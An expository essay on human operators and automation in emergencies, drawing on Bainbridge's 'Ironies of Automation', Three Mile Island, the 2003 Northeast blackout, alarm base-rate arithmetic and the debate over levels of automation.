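# Human operators and automation in emergencies: what aircraft, control rooms and self-driving cars have taught

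## What is left for the operator after automation

On a long airline flight, the autopilot does most of the steering, and the pilots spend hours watching instruments that seldom show anything unexpected. If the autopilot disconnects or an engine fails, they may have only seconds to act. Operators of power stations and chemical plants are in a similar position, as are drivers of partly automated cars. Since the middle of the twentieth century, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked whether someone who has mostly been watching can do what is needed in an emergency.

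Aircraft, power grids and modern cars are *cyber-physical systems*, in which computers sense and control physical things. Much of the human work left in them is *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it, and steps in when needed. A *takeover* is a planned or sudden transfer of control from the automation to the human. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when action can still help.

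Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a crew that took over from the autopilot very late. A Pan American Boeing 707 was cruising at 36,000 feet above the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not notice. The aircraft went into a steep descending spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the pilots recovered it. If they had noticed at once, they would have needed to make only a small correction.

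### Dividing the work between people and machines

Airlines had both safety and financial reasons to automate. More than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to "human error", a label Wiener and Curry found vague because it could cover mechanics, weather forecasters and air traffic controllers as well as pilots. They also cited an analysis of one large American carrier in which a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%. Automation could also reduce labour costs. According to FlightGlobal, one purpose of digital cockpit automation was to let wide-bodied airliners fly for the first time without a flight engineer, the crew member who looked after the engines and other systems. Inertial navigation systems, which work out an aircraft's position from its own movements, did the calculations of a human navigator.

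Fewer people in the cockpit supervised more equipment, and the equipment introduced new kinds of error. Wiener and Curry describe a crew in the southern hemisphere who entered their starting latitude into the navigation system as north instead of south. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error before take-off, and nobody could reset the system in the air, so the aircraft had to turn back.

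Researchers had by then been studying how to divide such work for thirty years. In 1950 the American Air Navigation Development Board paid for a study of the future of air traffic control. Ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote it, as *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), and included what engineers still call the Fitts list. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding fast, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction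 and computation, and doing many things at once.

Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list, which suggests giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and they described some of their own statements as little better than informed opinion. They also advised great caution about having automatic equipment control traffic while people monitored it and took over in a breakdown. People on long, inactive watches grow bored and sometimes fall asleep, they wrote, and a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having followed the traffic for some time beforehand. They preferred to have people do the active work and machines check them, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. They also noted that a pilot who relied heavily on the autopilot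 might lose some skill in manual flying.

Wiener and Curry called the lists clichés from the early days of ergonomics. By 1980 microprocessors had made it possible to automate many cockpit functions, so they asked whether a machine *should* do a task, not just whether it could, given the effect on the whole system of crew and aircraft. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone too far.

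A crash off California in March 1979 shows how automation can trigger the mistake it was built to prevent. Some twin-engined propeller aircraft carry a device that detects a loss of power during take-off and turns the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so that a hurried crew doesn't shut down the wrong engine. On a Nord 262 that had just left Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

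Wiener and Curry also saw benefits in automation. In 1974 Congress required the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew when the aircraft is flying too close to the ground. Pilots complained about false alarms, but Wiener and Curry credited the system with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain. Their more lasting contribution was to separate the automation of control from the automation of monitoring, which designers had tended to lump together. A machine may control the aircraft while people monitor it, or people may control the aircraft while a machine monitors them, and a designer can choose how far to automate each independently. The *degree of automation*, meaning how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does, therefore depends on several choices, whose effects experimenters later measured.

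Automation also has *modes*, which are states that determine what a given input or display means. An autopilot in navigation mode steers along a stored track over the ground, while in another mode it may hold the heading the pilot has selected. *The Future Flight Deck* warned that autopilots had acquired so many modes that pilots could become confused, especially when a mode changed without any action by the pilot.

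### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, connected these worries into one argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators altogether, which Bainbridge explained would not work and why. Strauch notes that by November 2016 about 1,800 scholarly works had cited her paper, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry.

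Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to eliminate him. But designers also make errors, which are a major source of operating problems. The operator is also left with whatever the designer does not know how to automate, which amounts to an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them. These are likely to include the hard cases, since designers cannot program a task they cannot specify in advance. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to suppress variation in human performance, although few of those measures would work without people's ability to adapt.

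Of the tasks that automation leaves to the operator, Bainbridge was most concerned about monitoring the automation and taking over from it. Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use, particularly the fine sense of how hard and when to act. An experienced plant operator who has to bring a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output moves there smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects, and sends the output swinging around the target. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice, and when the process responds oddly, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is controlling it badly. Simulator tests of pilots have since measured this loss of ability through lack of practice, called *skill decay*. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than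 average and a lighter workload.

Diagnosis also suffers without practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom theory alone. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill, but airline instructors had told them of noticeable losses. One training manager found that good first officers with only eight or nine months on a highly automated airliner had become inactive or complacent when they went back to the older Boeing 707, and his airline doubled part of their training.

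Even an operator in full practice needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge pointed out that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. In that time they took in the readings and also formed predictions and half-made decisions that they could use later. Researchers now call such knowledge *situation awareness*, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An operator who has not been controlling the process lacks this current knowledge and is *out of the loop*. If he has to act quickly, he acts on minimal information because he has had no time to check and think. The 15 to 30 minutes shows how long experienced operators took when they could choose, but it comes from shift practice in process plants and should not be assumed to hold for cockpits or cars.

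### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge thought monitoring was difficult because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She relied on work from the 1940s by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose subjects watched a clock-like dial for the occasional double step of its pointer. They missed more of these steps as the session went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

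Later evidence supports the claim that monitoring gets worse over time, but not that sustained monitoring is impossible. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, presents results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from nearly 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to a little above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Observers at that level are still monitoring, but a plant that depended on them would miss nearly half the signals.

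Real failures are far rarer than 30 an hour, and people seem to miss a larger share of signals when they are rare. In a 1969 experiment described in the review, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of displays contained a larger disc. When larger discs were rarer, people reported a smaller proportion of them and gave fewer false alarms, which suggests that they were more cautious about responding. Studies disagree about why detection declines over time. Some find that observers grow more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, while others find that they become worse at telling a signal from its background. Observers may also look away or let their minds wander for a while. The remedies are better established. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or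 feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Bainbridge saw that habit, as well as fatigue, makes operators worse at monitoring. If automatic equipment has run acceptably for a long time, the operator will not watch it effectively. This is *automation complacency*, watching a reliable system less closely than its possible failures require. Managers had tried to force operators to pay attention by making them write down readings at intervals, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous, because it works often enough that operators trust it even though it still needs watching.

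A related error is *automation bias*, which means trusting a machine's advice, or the lack of an alert, over other evidence. At Denver in November 1976, the control column of a DC-9 began to shake at about 150 knots during the take-off run, warning of a stall. Airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings before. They abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, which severely damaged the aircraft and injured some passengers. In hindsight, the crew trusted a false alarm over accurate instruments, but Wiener and Curry judged that they had little choice, because staying on the ground risked a lesser accident than taking off in an aircraft that might not fly. Labelling a decision "bias" can hide how reasonable it was when the crew had only a second or so to make it.

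Bainbridge argued that even an alert operator who trusts the computer exactly as much as it deserves cannot check its decisions in real time, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If he disagrees with one, he has no good ground for preferring his own opinion, because the designers brought in the computer to improve on human judgment. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Of the problems she described, this is the one that better training helps least. It is most serious when the quality of a decision shows only later, and less so when the result is visible at once, since an operator can often see that a tank is overflowing without following the computer's reasoning.

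In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described monitoring an automated process as a very boring but very responsible job that gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

Bainbridge summed up the difficulty as a paradox: automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control can do. She did not test this herself, and other researchers' experiments have had mixed results. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic controller. Bainbridge reported a study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single simple task, but an autopilot gave better results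 in a busy cockpit simulator. An autopilot can free a pilot to think about an emergency, so removing automation does not always help.

### Matching the remedy to the speed of the failure

Bainbridge's remedies depend first on whether the system can stop in a *safe state*, a condition it can enter and hold without human help, such as a car stopped off the road. She advised automating shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive. The hard cases are systems that a person or machine must stabilise because stopping is complex, expensive or, for an aircraft in the air, impossible.

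What an operator can do in an emergency depends on how fast the failure unfolds. If it unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, no operator can help, however attentive, and a reliable automatic response is needed, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Somewhat slower failures allow what Lisanne Bainbridge called overlearned responses, actions that a person has practised so often that they need almost no thought. These can give operators more time, but they require frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the system to be sure that the drills cover every category of failure. If the response needs more actions than a person can make in the time available, the machine must make some of them. Operators can work out what is happening and shut the process down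 by hand only if it can be left for several minutes.

Her example of a failure within seconds was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. The accident at Denver suggests that the time available to respond depends on the stage of the flight rather than on the industry. A crew at cruising altitude may have minutes, while a crew about to leave the runway has almost none.

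A person or a machine must detect a failure before it can be dealt with. People are bad at watching for rare events, so Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms, if necessary with further alarms to show when an alarm had failed. She saw that there could be too many alarms, and that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators more than it helped them. The number of cockpit alerts was already growing. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. Bainbridge suggested software to analyse alarms. She also favoured hard-wired displays for the most important readings, so that operators used to computer screens would still have those readings if the computer failed.

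She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady, which hides the leak until it is too large to correct. Equipment should therefore monitor for unusual effort as well as unusual results. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their height of 2,000 feet. A chime signalled the descent, and a radar controller who had seen it asked them an ambiguous question, but neither drew the three crew members' attention from the light. They flew into the ground on a clear night with working instruments. An automatic system therefore has to make its failure obvious even to a crew concentrating on something else.

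Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for solving problems with the information at hand. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the plant for their intelligence. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because it hardly ever needs a human to step in.

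### The time budget

One can put Bainbridge's distinctions of speed into a single condition. A human takeover can succeed only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

where the time available is the time budget, counted from the first sign of trouble. The condition is necessary and far from sufficient, since an operator can choose the wrong action in good time.

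In an invented example, a chemical tank stands at 80 °C and becomes dangerous at 110 °C. Its cooling pump stops, and the thermometer reading immediately starts to rise by 6 °C a minute, so the tank reaches the danger point after 300 seconds. A backup cooling valve needs 60 seconds to take effect, so the operator has 240 seconds to notice the problem and open the valve. The operator needs 60 seconds to understand the problem, 15 to choose the backup valve and 30 to open it. If he is watching the thermometer and notices the rise after 20 seconds, he has the valve open after 125 seconds and the tank is safe.

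If the operator instead depends on an alarm set at 95 °C, it sounds after 150 seconds and the total becomes 255 seconds, which is 15 seconds too late. Setting the alarm at 89 °C would make it sound after 90 seconds and bring the total down to 195, but cause more false alarms. Alternatively, the plant could drill its operators until understanding and choosing together took 30 seconds instead of 75, which would give a total of 210 with the original alarm. But an operator who is out of the loop may need 150 seconds just to understand the situation, and then even the earlier alarm gives a total of 285 seconds, which is too late. With an automatic valve, the operator would no longer need to respond in time, but he would also lose one more task that keeps him in practice.

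The four stages overlap in practice, and people go back from one to another. Some stages also take a minimum time that no training can remove. Fitts and colleagues cite measurements from 1947 in which experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see and asked them to level the aircraft. On average, the pilots began moving the controls after 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground and 1.55 seconds when they had only instruments. Those pilots knew that they would have to recover the aircraft, and someone who is busy with another problem, such as a light bulb, takes much longer to respond.

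Asking the same five questions about each emergency helps when comparing different industries. What had the designers automated? How did the emergency reach the human? How much time was there? What information and practice did the human have? Who was held responsible for the result?

In 1978 an airline captain approached Rochester, New York, much too fast to land safely. A ground proximity warning system monitored the approach automatically and gave him three separate alerts, but he had to act on them himself. He had time to break off the landing and climb away. His airspeed indicator was working, and company procedure told him to respond to such alerts, though his copilot had not made the required calls about speed. He crossed the start of the runway at 184 knots, 61 above the proper speed, touched down about halfway along it and ran off the far end. One person was seriously hurt. The US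 National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the captain's complete lack of awareness of his speed, and named the copilot's failure to make the speed calls as a contributing factor.

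## Control rooms: alarms, and how much to automate

The captain at Rochester had a working airspeed indicator and three correct alerts. In March 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had more than two hours to stop a leak, but a light on their panel misled them and more than 100 alarms went off. People in a control room cannot see the valves or power lines they control, so they depend on instruments, alarms and telephone calls. A fault in one of these can be as dangerous as a fault in the plant.

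### A light that showed a command

Three Mile Island used water under high pressure to carry heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps for this second supply stopped. For the first few seconds the automatic systems worked as designed. They shut down the turbine, opened a relief valve to lower the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, and dropped control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. The fuel still needed cooling because radioactive decay continued to produce about 6% of its former heat.

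Thirteen seconds into the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor system. The operators looked at an indicator light and concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

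Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically, which was the right response to a leak, and began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that if the pumps had been left alone, they would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

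Frederick cut the flow because the water level was rising fast in the pressuriser, a tank that kept the cooling water under pressure. The operators used that level to judge how much water was in the whole system. They had learned in training never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because the pressure would then become hard to control and might damage the equipment. A high level in the pressuriser normally meant there was plenty of water. But the leak had lowered the pressure so much that water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the system lost water.

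Other readings pointed to a leak. Pressure was falling, and the pipe below the relief valve was hot. One emergency procedure gave 200°F in that pipe as the sign of an open valve, and recorders later showed the pipe had reached 285°F. However, a valve had been leaking slightly for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings around 200°F on ordinary days. He attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening at the start. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, but the crew did not connect this with the valve either.

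The alarms did little to help them put these signs together. More than 100 sounded early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust said afterwards. The panel was of limited use even on normal days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. The engineers who designed the control room had recognised that too many alarms were dangerous but had not solved the problem. The plant's owner took no action when an operator complained about the room after an incident in 1978.

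The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Investigators heard conflicting accounts of why. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the backup valve on a conference call. Frederick once testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but he also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. If the engineer or the supervisor prompted the decision, the prompt came from someone who had not spent two hours working from the wrong diagnosis. By the time the operators closed the valve, part of the core was above the water, and some of the fuel had probably already burst its metal casing.

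The crew had a long time to act for an emergency, and closing the backup valve was easy, but they spent nearly all of the two hours trying to understand what was happening. They were trained and licensed, but they said later that they had never met this combination of events in the plant or in a simulator. The written procedure for a stuck valve also did not state that cooling water would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve.

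The commission found that the operators had made improper decisions, but it spread the responsibility much more widely. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, apparently because they saw the pressuriser level rising. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, passed the lesson on to other plants. Two crews at different plants had made the same mistake, which suggests that it came from the training and instruments they shared rather than from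 a weakness of the crew on duty.

*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) cites Three Mile Island and proposes physical controls that move to show what an automatic system is doing. A switch would flip when the automation changed a setting, and an emergency stop button would become more prominent as a chemical plant approached its limits. The proposal rests on early prototypes, and the paper does not test whether operators do better with them. Such a switch would have helped at Three Mile Island only if a sensor on the valve itself had moved it. A switch moved by the signal to close the valve would have misled the crew as the light did.

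### An alarm system that stopped without warning

Alarms overwhelmed the operators at Three Mile Island. On 14 August 2003, the alarms in an Ohio control room stopped working, and nobody there realised it for more than an hour.

FirstEnergy, an electricity company, ran its part of the grid through an energy management system that collected readings from substations, displayed them on screens, and raised an alarm when a line went out of service or a measurement passed a limit. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm program had probably stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until it overflowed the space set aside for it. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault was somewhere in software compiled from four million lines of code.

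The rest of the system generally kept working, collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched through the screens by hand, though slowly. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn them of that failure, although Bainbridge had recommended one twenty years earlier.

The backup computer did not help. When the main computer running the alarm program failed at 14:41, the system automatically transferred its programs to the backup, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. A spare computer protects against broken hardware, but not against a fault in the software transferred to it.

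Each computer failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who set to work without telling the operators. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main computer. Its diagnostic checks showed that all the expected programs were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was one of those running, but it was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through, and did not learn that the alarms were still out until an operator told them at 15:42.

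Meanwhile the operators received several hints. Callers mentioned that remote terminals had failed. Totals on one set of pages did not update. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took as long as 59, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because the computers had stopped sending them new values. At 14:32 American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, called to ask about a high-voltage line that had briefly gone out of service. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant.

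At 15:05 the grid itself began to fail. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath its high-voltage lines, and over 36 minutes three of them touched trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. As each line shut down, its power moved to the remaining lines, which grew hotter and sagged lower. The second was at 88% of its rating when it failed, and the third was at 93% of its emergency rating.

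A second organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. MISO oversaw grid reliability across several companies' territories and had software that calculated what would happen if another line failed. An analyst there had switched off the software's automatic five-minute schedule to correct an error, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Because of this and a later data problem, the software was effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04. MISO received a signal when FirstEnergy's first line failed, but its screens showed a change in some circuit breakers rather than the loss of a line, so its operators missed the significance.

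By about 15:46 the only way to avoid the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. At 16:06 another important line failed, and lines and power stations began shutting down across the region to prevent damage. The blackout affected eight American states and Ontario and cut power to as many as 50 million people, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004).

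The operators had about 40 minutes to act, from the first line failure to 15:46. Industry rules required them to return an insecure grid to a safe condition within 30 minutes, so a crew that noticed the problem at once might have managed it. The FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff about the alarms only when about four minutes were left. The two groups then discussed a full restart but decided against it, because it would have taken more of the system out of service while the grid was precarious.

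Regular test alarms, a simple precaution, might have changed this. If the system had sent one through the same program every five minutes, the operators would have noticed that one was missing by about 14:20, 45 minutes before the first of the three lines failed for good. The same test would have shown the computer staff at 15:08 that their restart had not worked. Their diagnostics checked whether the program was running, but they needed to know whether an alarm could still get from a substation to an operator.

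In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry body that set the reliability rules, traced the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations. It specifically rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That was reasonable, because FirstEnergy's staff said the alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, and the company had made no major update to the system since 1998. The company also had not studied how its grid would cope with losing several pieces of equipment at once, and the operators on duty had made none of these decisions.

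### What an alarm is worth when faults are rare

FirstEnergy's operators needed more alarms, while those at Three Mile Island needed fewer. Engineers find it hard to get the number right, partly for arithmetical reasons.

Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds in 1% of fault-free checks, and 1 check in 1,000 has a fault. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also sound in 1% of the other 99,900 checks, producing 999 false alarms. The operator will therefore hear 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are true.

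In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *d* the share of faults that the alarm detects, and *f* the share of normal checks that set it off, then

share of alarms that are true = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. An alarm that caught every fault would give 100 true alarms out of 1,099, still about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to about half. The rarity of faults matters just as much, as the table shows for an alarm with the original accuracy.

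| Checks with a fault | True alarms in 100,000 checks | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

If engineers make a plant ten times more reliable but leave its alarms unchanged, each alarm becomes much less likely to indicate a real fault. When ten alarms in eleven are false, operators learn from experience to expect a false alarm, and that expectation is accurate.

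An operator should not necessarily ignore alarms when only 9% of them are real. He investigates about 11 alarms for each real fault, and if each check takes a minute and the fault could destroy a reactor core, the effort is well worth it. The low figure matters more when the response is disruptive. No operator would black out parts of two cities on a 9% chance that it was necessary, so he needs confirmation first. A second alarm of the same accuracy would provide it, sounding in 98 of the 99 true cases and about 10 of the 999 false ones. When both sound, the chance of a real fault is about 91%.

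This works only if the two alarms go wrong independently. In an alarm flood they usually don't, because one event can set off dozens of alarms. The hundredth alarm at Three Mile Island probably added very little information to the first few. A second measurement of a different kind, such as the valve's position, would have helped the crew more.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. With the same figures, silence from a working alarm divides the odds of a fault by 99. But if there is a 1 in 10 chance that the alarm software has frozen, silence occurs in about 11% of faults and 99% of normal checks, so it divides the odds by only about 9. An operator who hears that terminals have failed and totals are not updating has reason to give much less weight to silence and more to a phone call from a neighbouring utility about a lost line. FirstEnergy's operators relied on the silence as if the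 alarms were certainly working. That was automation bias, but nothing in the control room clearly linked the computer trouble to the alarms.

### Complacency in the laboratory

The figures above assume that someone pays equal attention to every check. Wiener and Curry had suspected that people stop watching equipment that usually works, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in a 1993 paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

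The automatic system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the faults the system missed than the others did. When watching for engine faults was the only task, participants caught the missed faults very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

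The second result suggests that complacency comes mostly from dividing attention. If a machine seems to be doing one of a person's three jobs adequately, that person will spend their time on the other two. This is sensible as long as the machine works, which may be why telling people to concentrate helps so little. The result also seems to fit Ohio, where the operators were busy with low voltages and telephone calls.

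But the experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a real plant. Even at its more reliable setting, the automatic system missed about one fault in eight, which no power company would accept. The participants also saw several failures within an hour or two and could learn from them, while an operator may go years without seeing one. If anything, the rarity of failures should make real operators less watchful, although they also have more training, colleagues to help them, and far more to lose.

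Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, which would help keep operators alert without making the equipment less reliable. Another option is adaptive automation, which gives tasks to the operator or takes them back depending on the situation and the operator's workload or recent performance. This keeps people involved, but it also gives them more changes of control to follow.

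### Does more automation make failures worse?

A designer has to decide how much of a task to automate. Researchers commonly describe this choice using a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which divides a task into four successive stages: sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. In the earlier example of the chemical tank, software might display the temperature, calculate how many minutes remain before the danger point, recommend opening the backup valve, or open the valve itself. The degree of automation rises as software takes on later stages and as it does more of the work within a stage.

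Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on the effects of automation. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had somewhat less work, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them.

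This boundary makes sense in light of Three Mile Island. An operator who receives an analysis must still form some picture of the plant to decide what to do, but one who receives a decision can approve it without such a picture, and may not realize he lacks one until the system stops providing decisions. On this evidence, designers should be more cautious about automating the choice of action than the display or analysis of readings.

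Researchers have disputed how far the finding applies. David Kaber, an engineer who did some of the early work on levels of automation, questioned whether such models were much use to designers, partly because individual experiments showed inconsistent trends. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of these concerns.

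Jamieson and Skraaning made a more basic objection. They accepted that Onnasch and her colleagues had selected their 18 studies reasonably. But they agreed with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about Three Mile Island, that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not only in degree. The behaviour of a nuclear plant emerges from so many interacting parts that, in their view, nobody can predict from experiments on simpler tasks how its operators will perform. They preferred to draw design principles from studies of real work settings.

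They also ran such a test with licensed nuclear operators, who dealt with plant events in a full-scale simulator under different degrees of automation. The expected trade-off did not appear. This evidence is important because licensed operators know their plant well, work in crews and follow written procedures, unlike volunteers who have just learned a computer task. Any of these differences could protect the operators from the losses seen in the laboratory.

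Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the simulator study had not properly tested the trade-off, which they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, had no measure of routine performance, and assessed situation awareness in the wrong way. They also thought the study might have had too few participants to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

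The objection about numbers is serious for any simulator study. By a standard calculation, an experimenter needs to test about 34 crews, each in both conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, equal to half the normal variation between measurements. Few studies can get that many, because licensed crews are scarce and simulator time is expensive. A study with eight crews could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal in an accident. Without a measure of routine performance, the study also could not show whether the operators had gained anything from the automation, which is one side of the trade-off.

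Neither side has proved its case. The 18 experiments make it likely that people perform worse when automation fails if more of the task was automated, at least when the task is fairly simple, but they cannot establish how large this effect is in a nuclear plant. The simulator study shows that the effect is not large and universal enough to appear in every study. Designers would do best to treat the trade-off as a real risk and measure it in their own plants with their own crews.

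More recently, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of partly automated cars because earlier findings were mixed. Some had found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental work, while others had found about the same level as in manual driving. Findings therefore conflict outside nuclear simulators too, although research on drivers cannot settle what happens to a trained control room crew.

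### How rare failures have to be

If the trade-off exists, then whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Let *b* be the benefit of the extra automation in each case where it works, *c* the extra cost in each case where it fails, and *p* the share of cases in which it fails. On average, the extra automation pays if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*

which is the same as *p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

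If the automation does 1 unit better than manual control in each routine case and 100 units worse in each failure, it is worthwhile only when fewer than 1 case in 101 is a failure. With 1 failure in 1,000 cases, it gains 999 units and loses 100, so it is clearly worthwhile. With 1 failure in 50, it gains 980 units over 1,000 cases and loses 2,000. If it does 10,000 units worse in each failure, the limit becomes 1 in 10,001.

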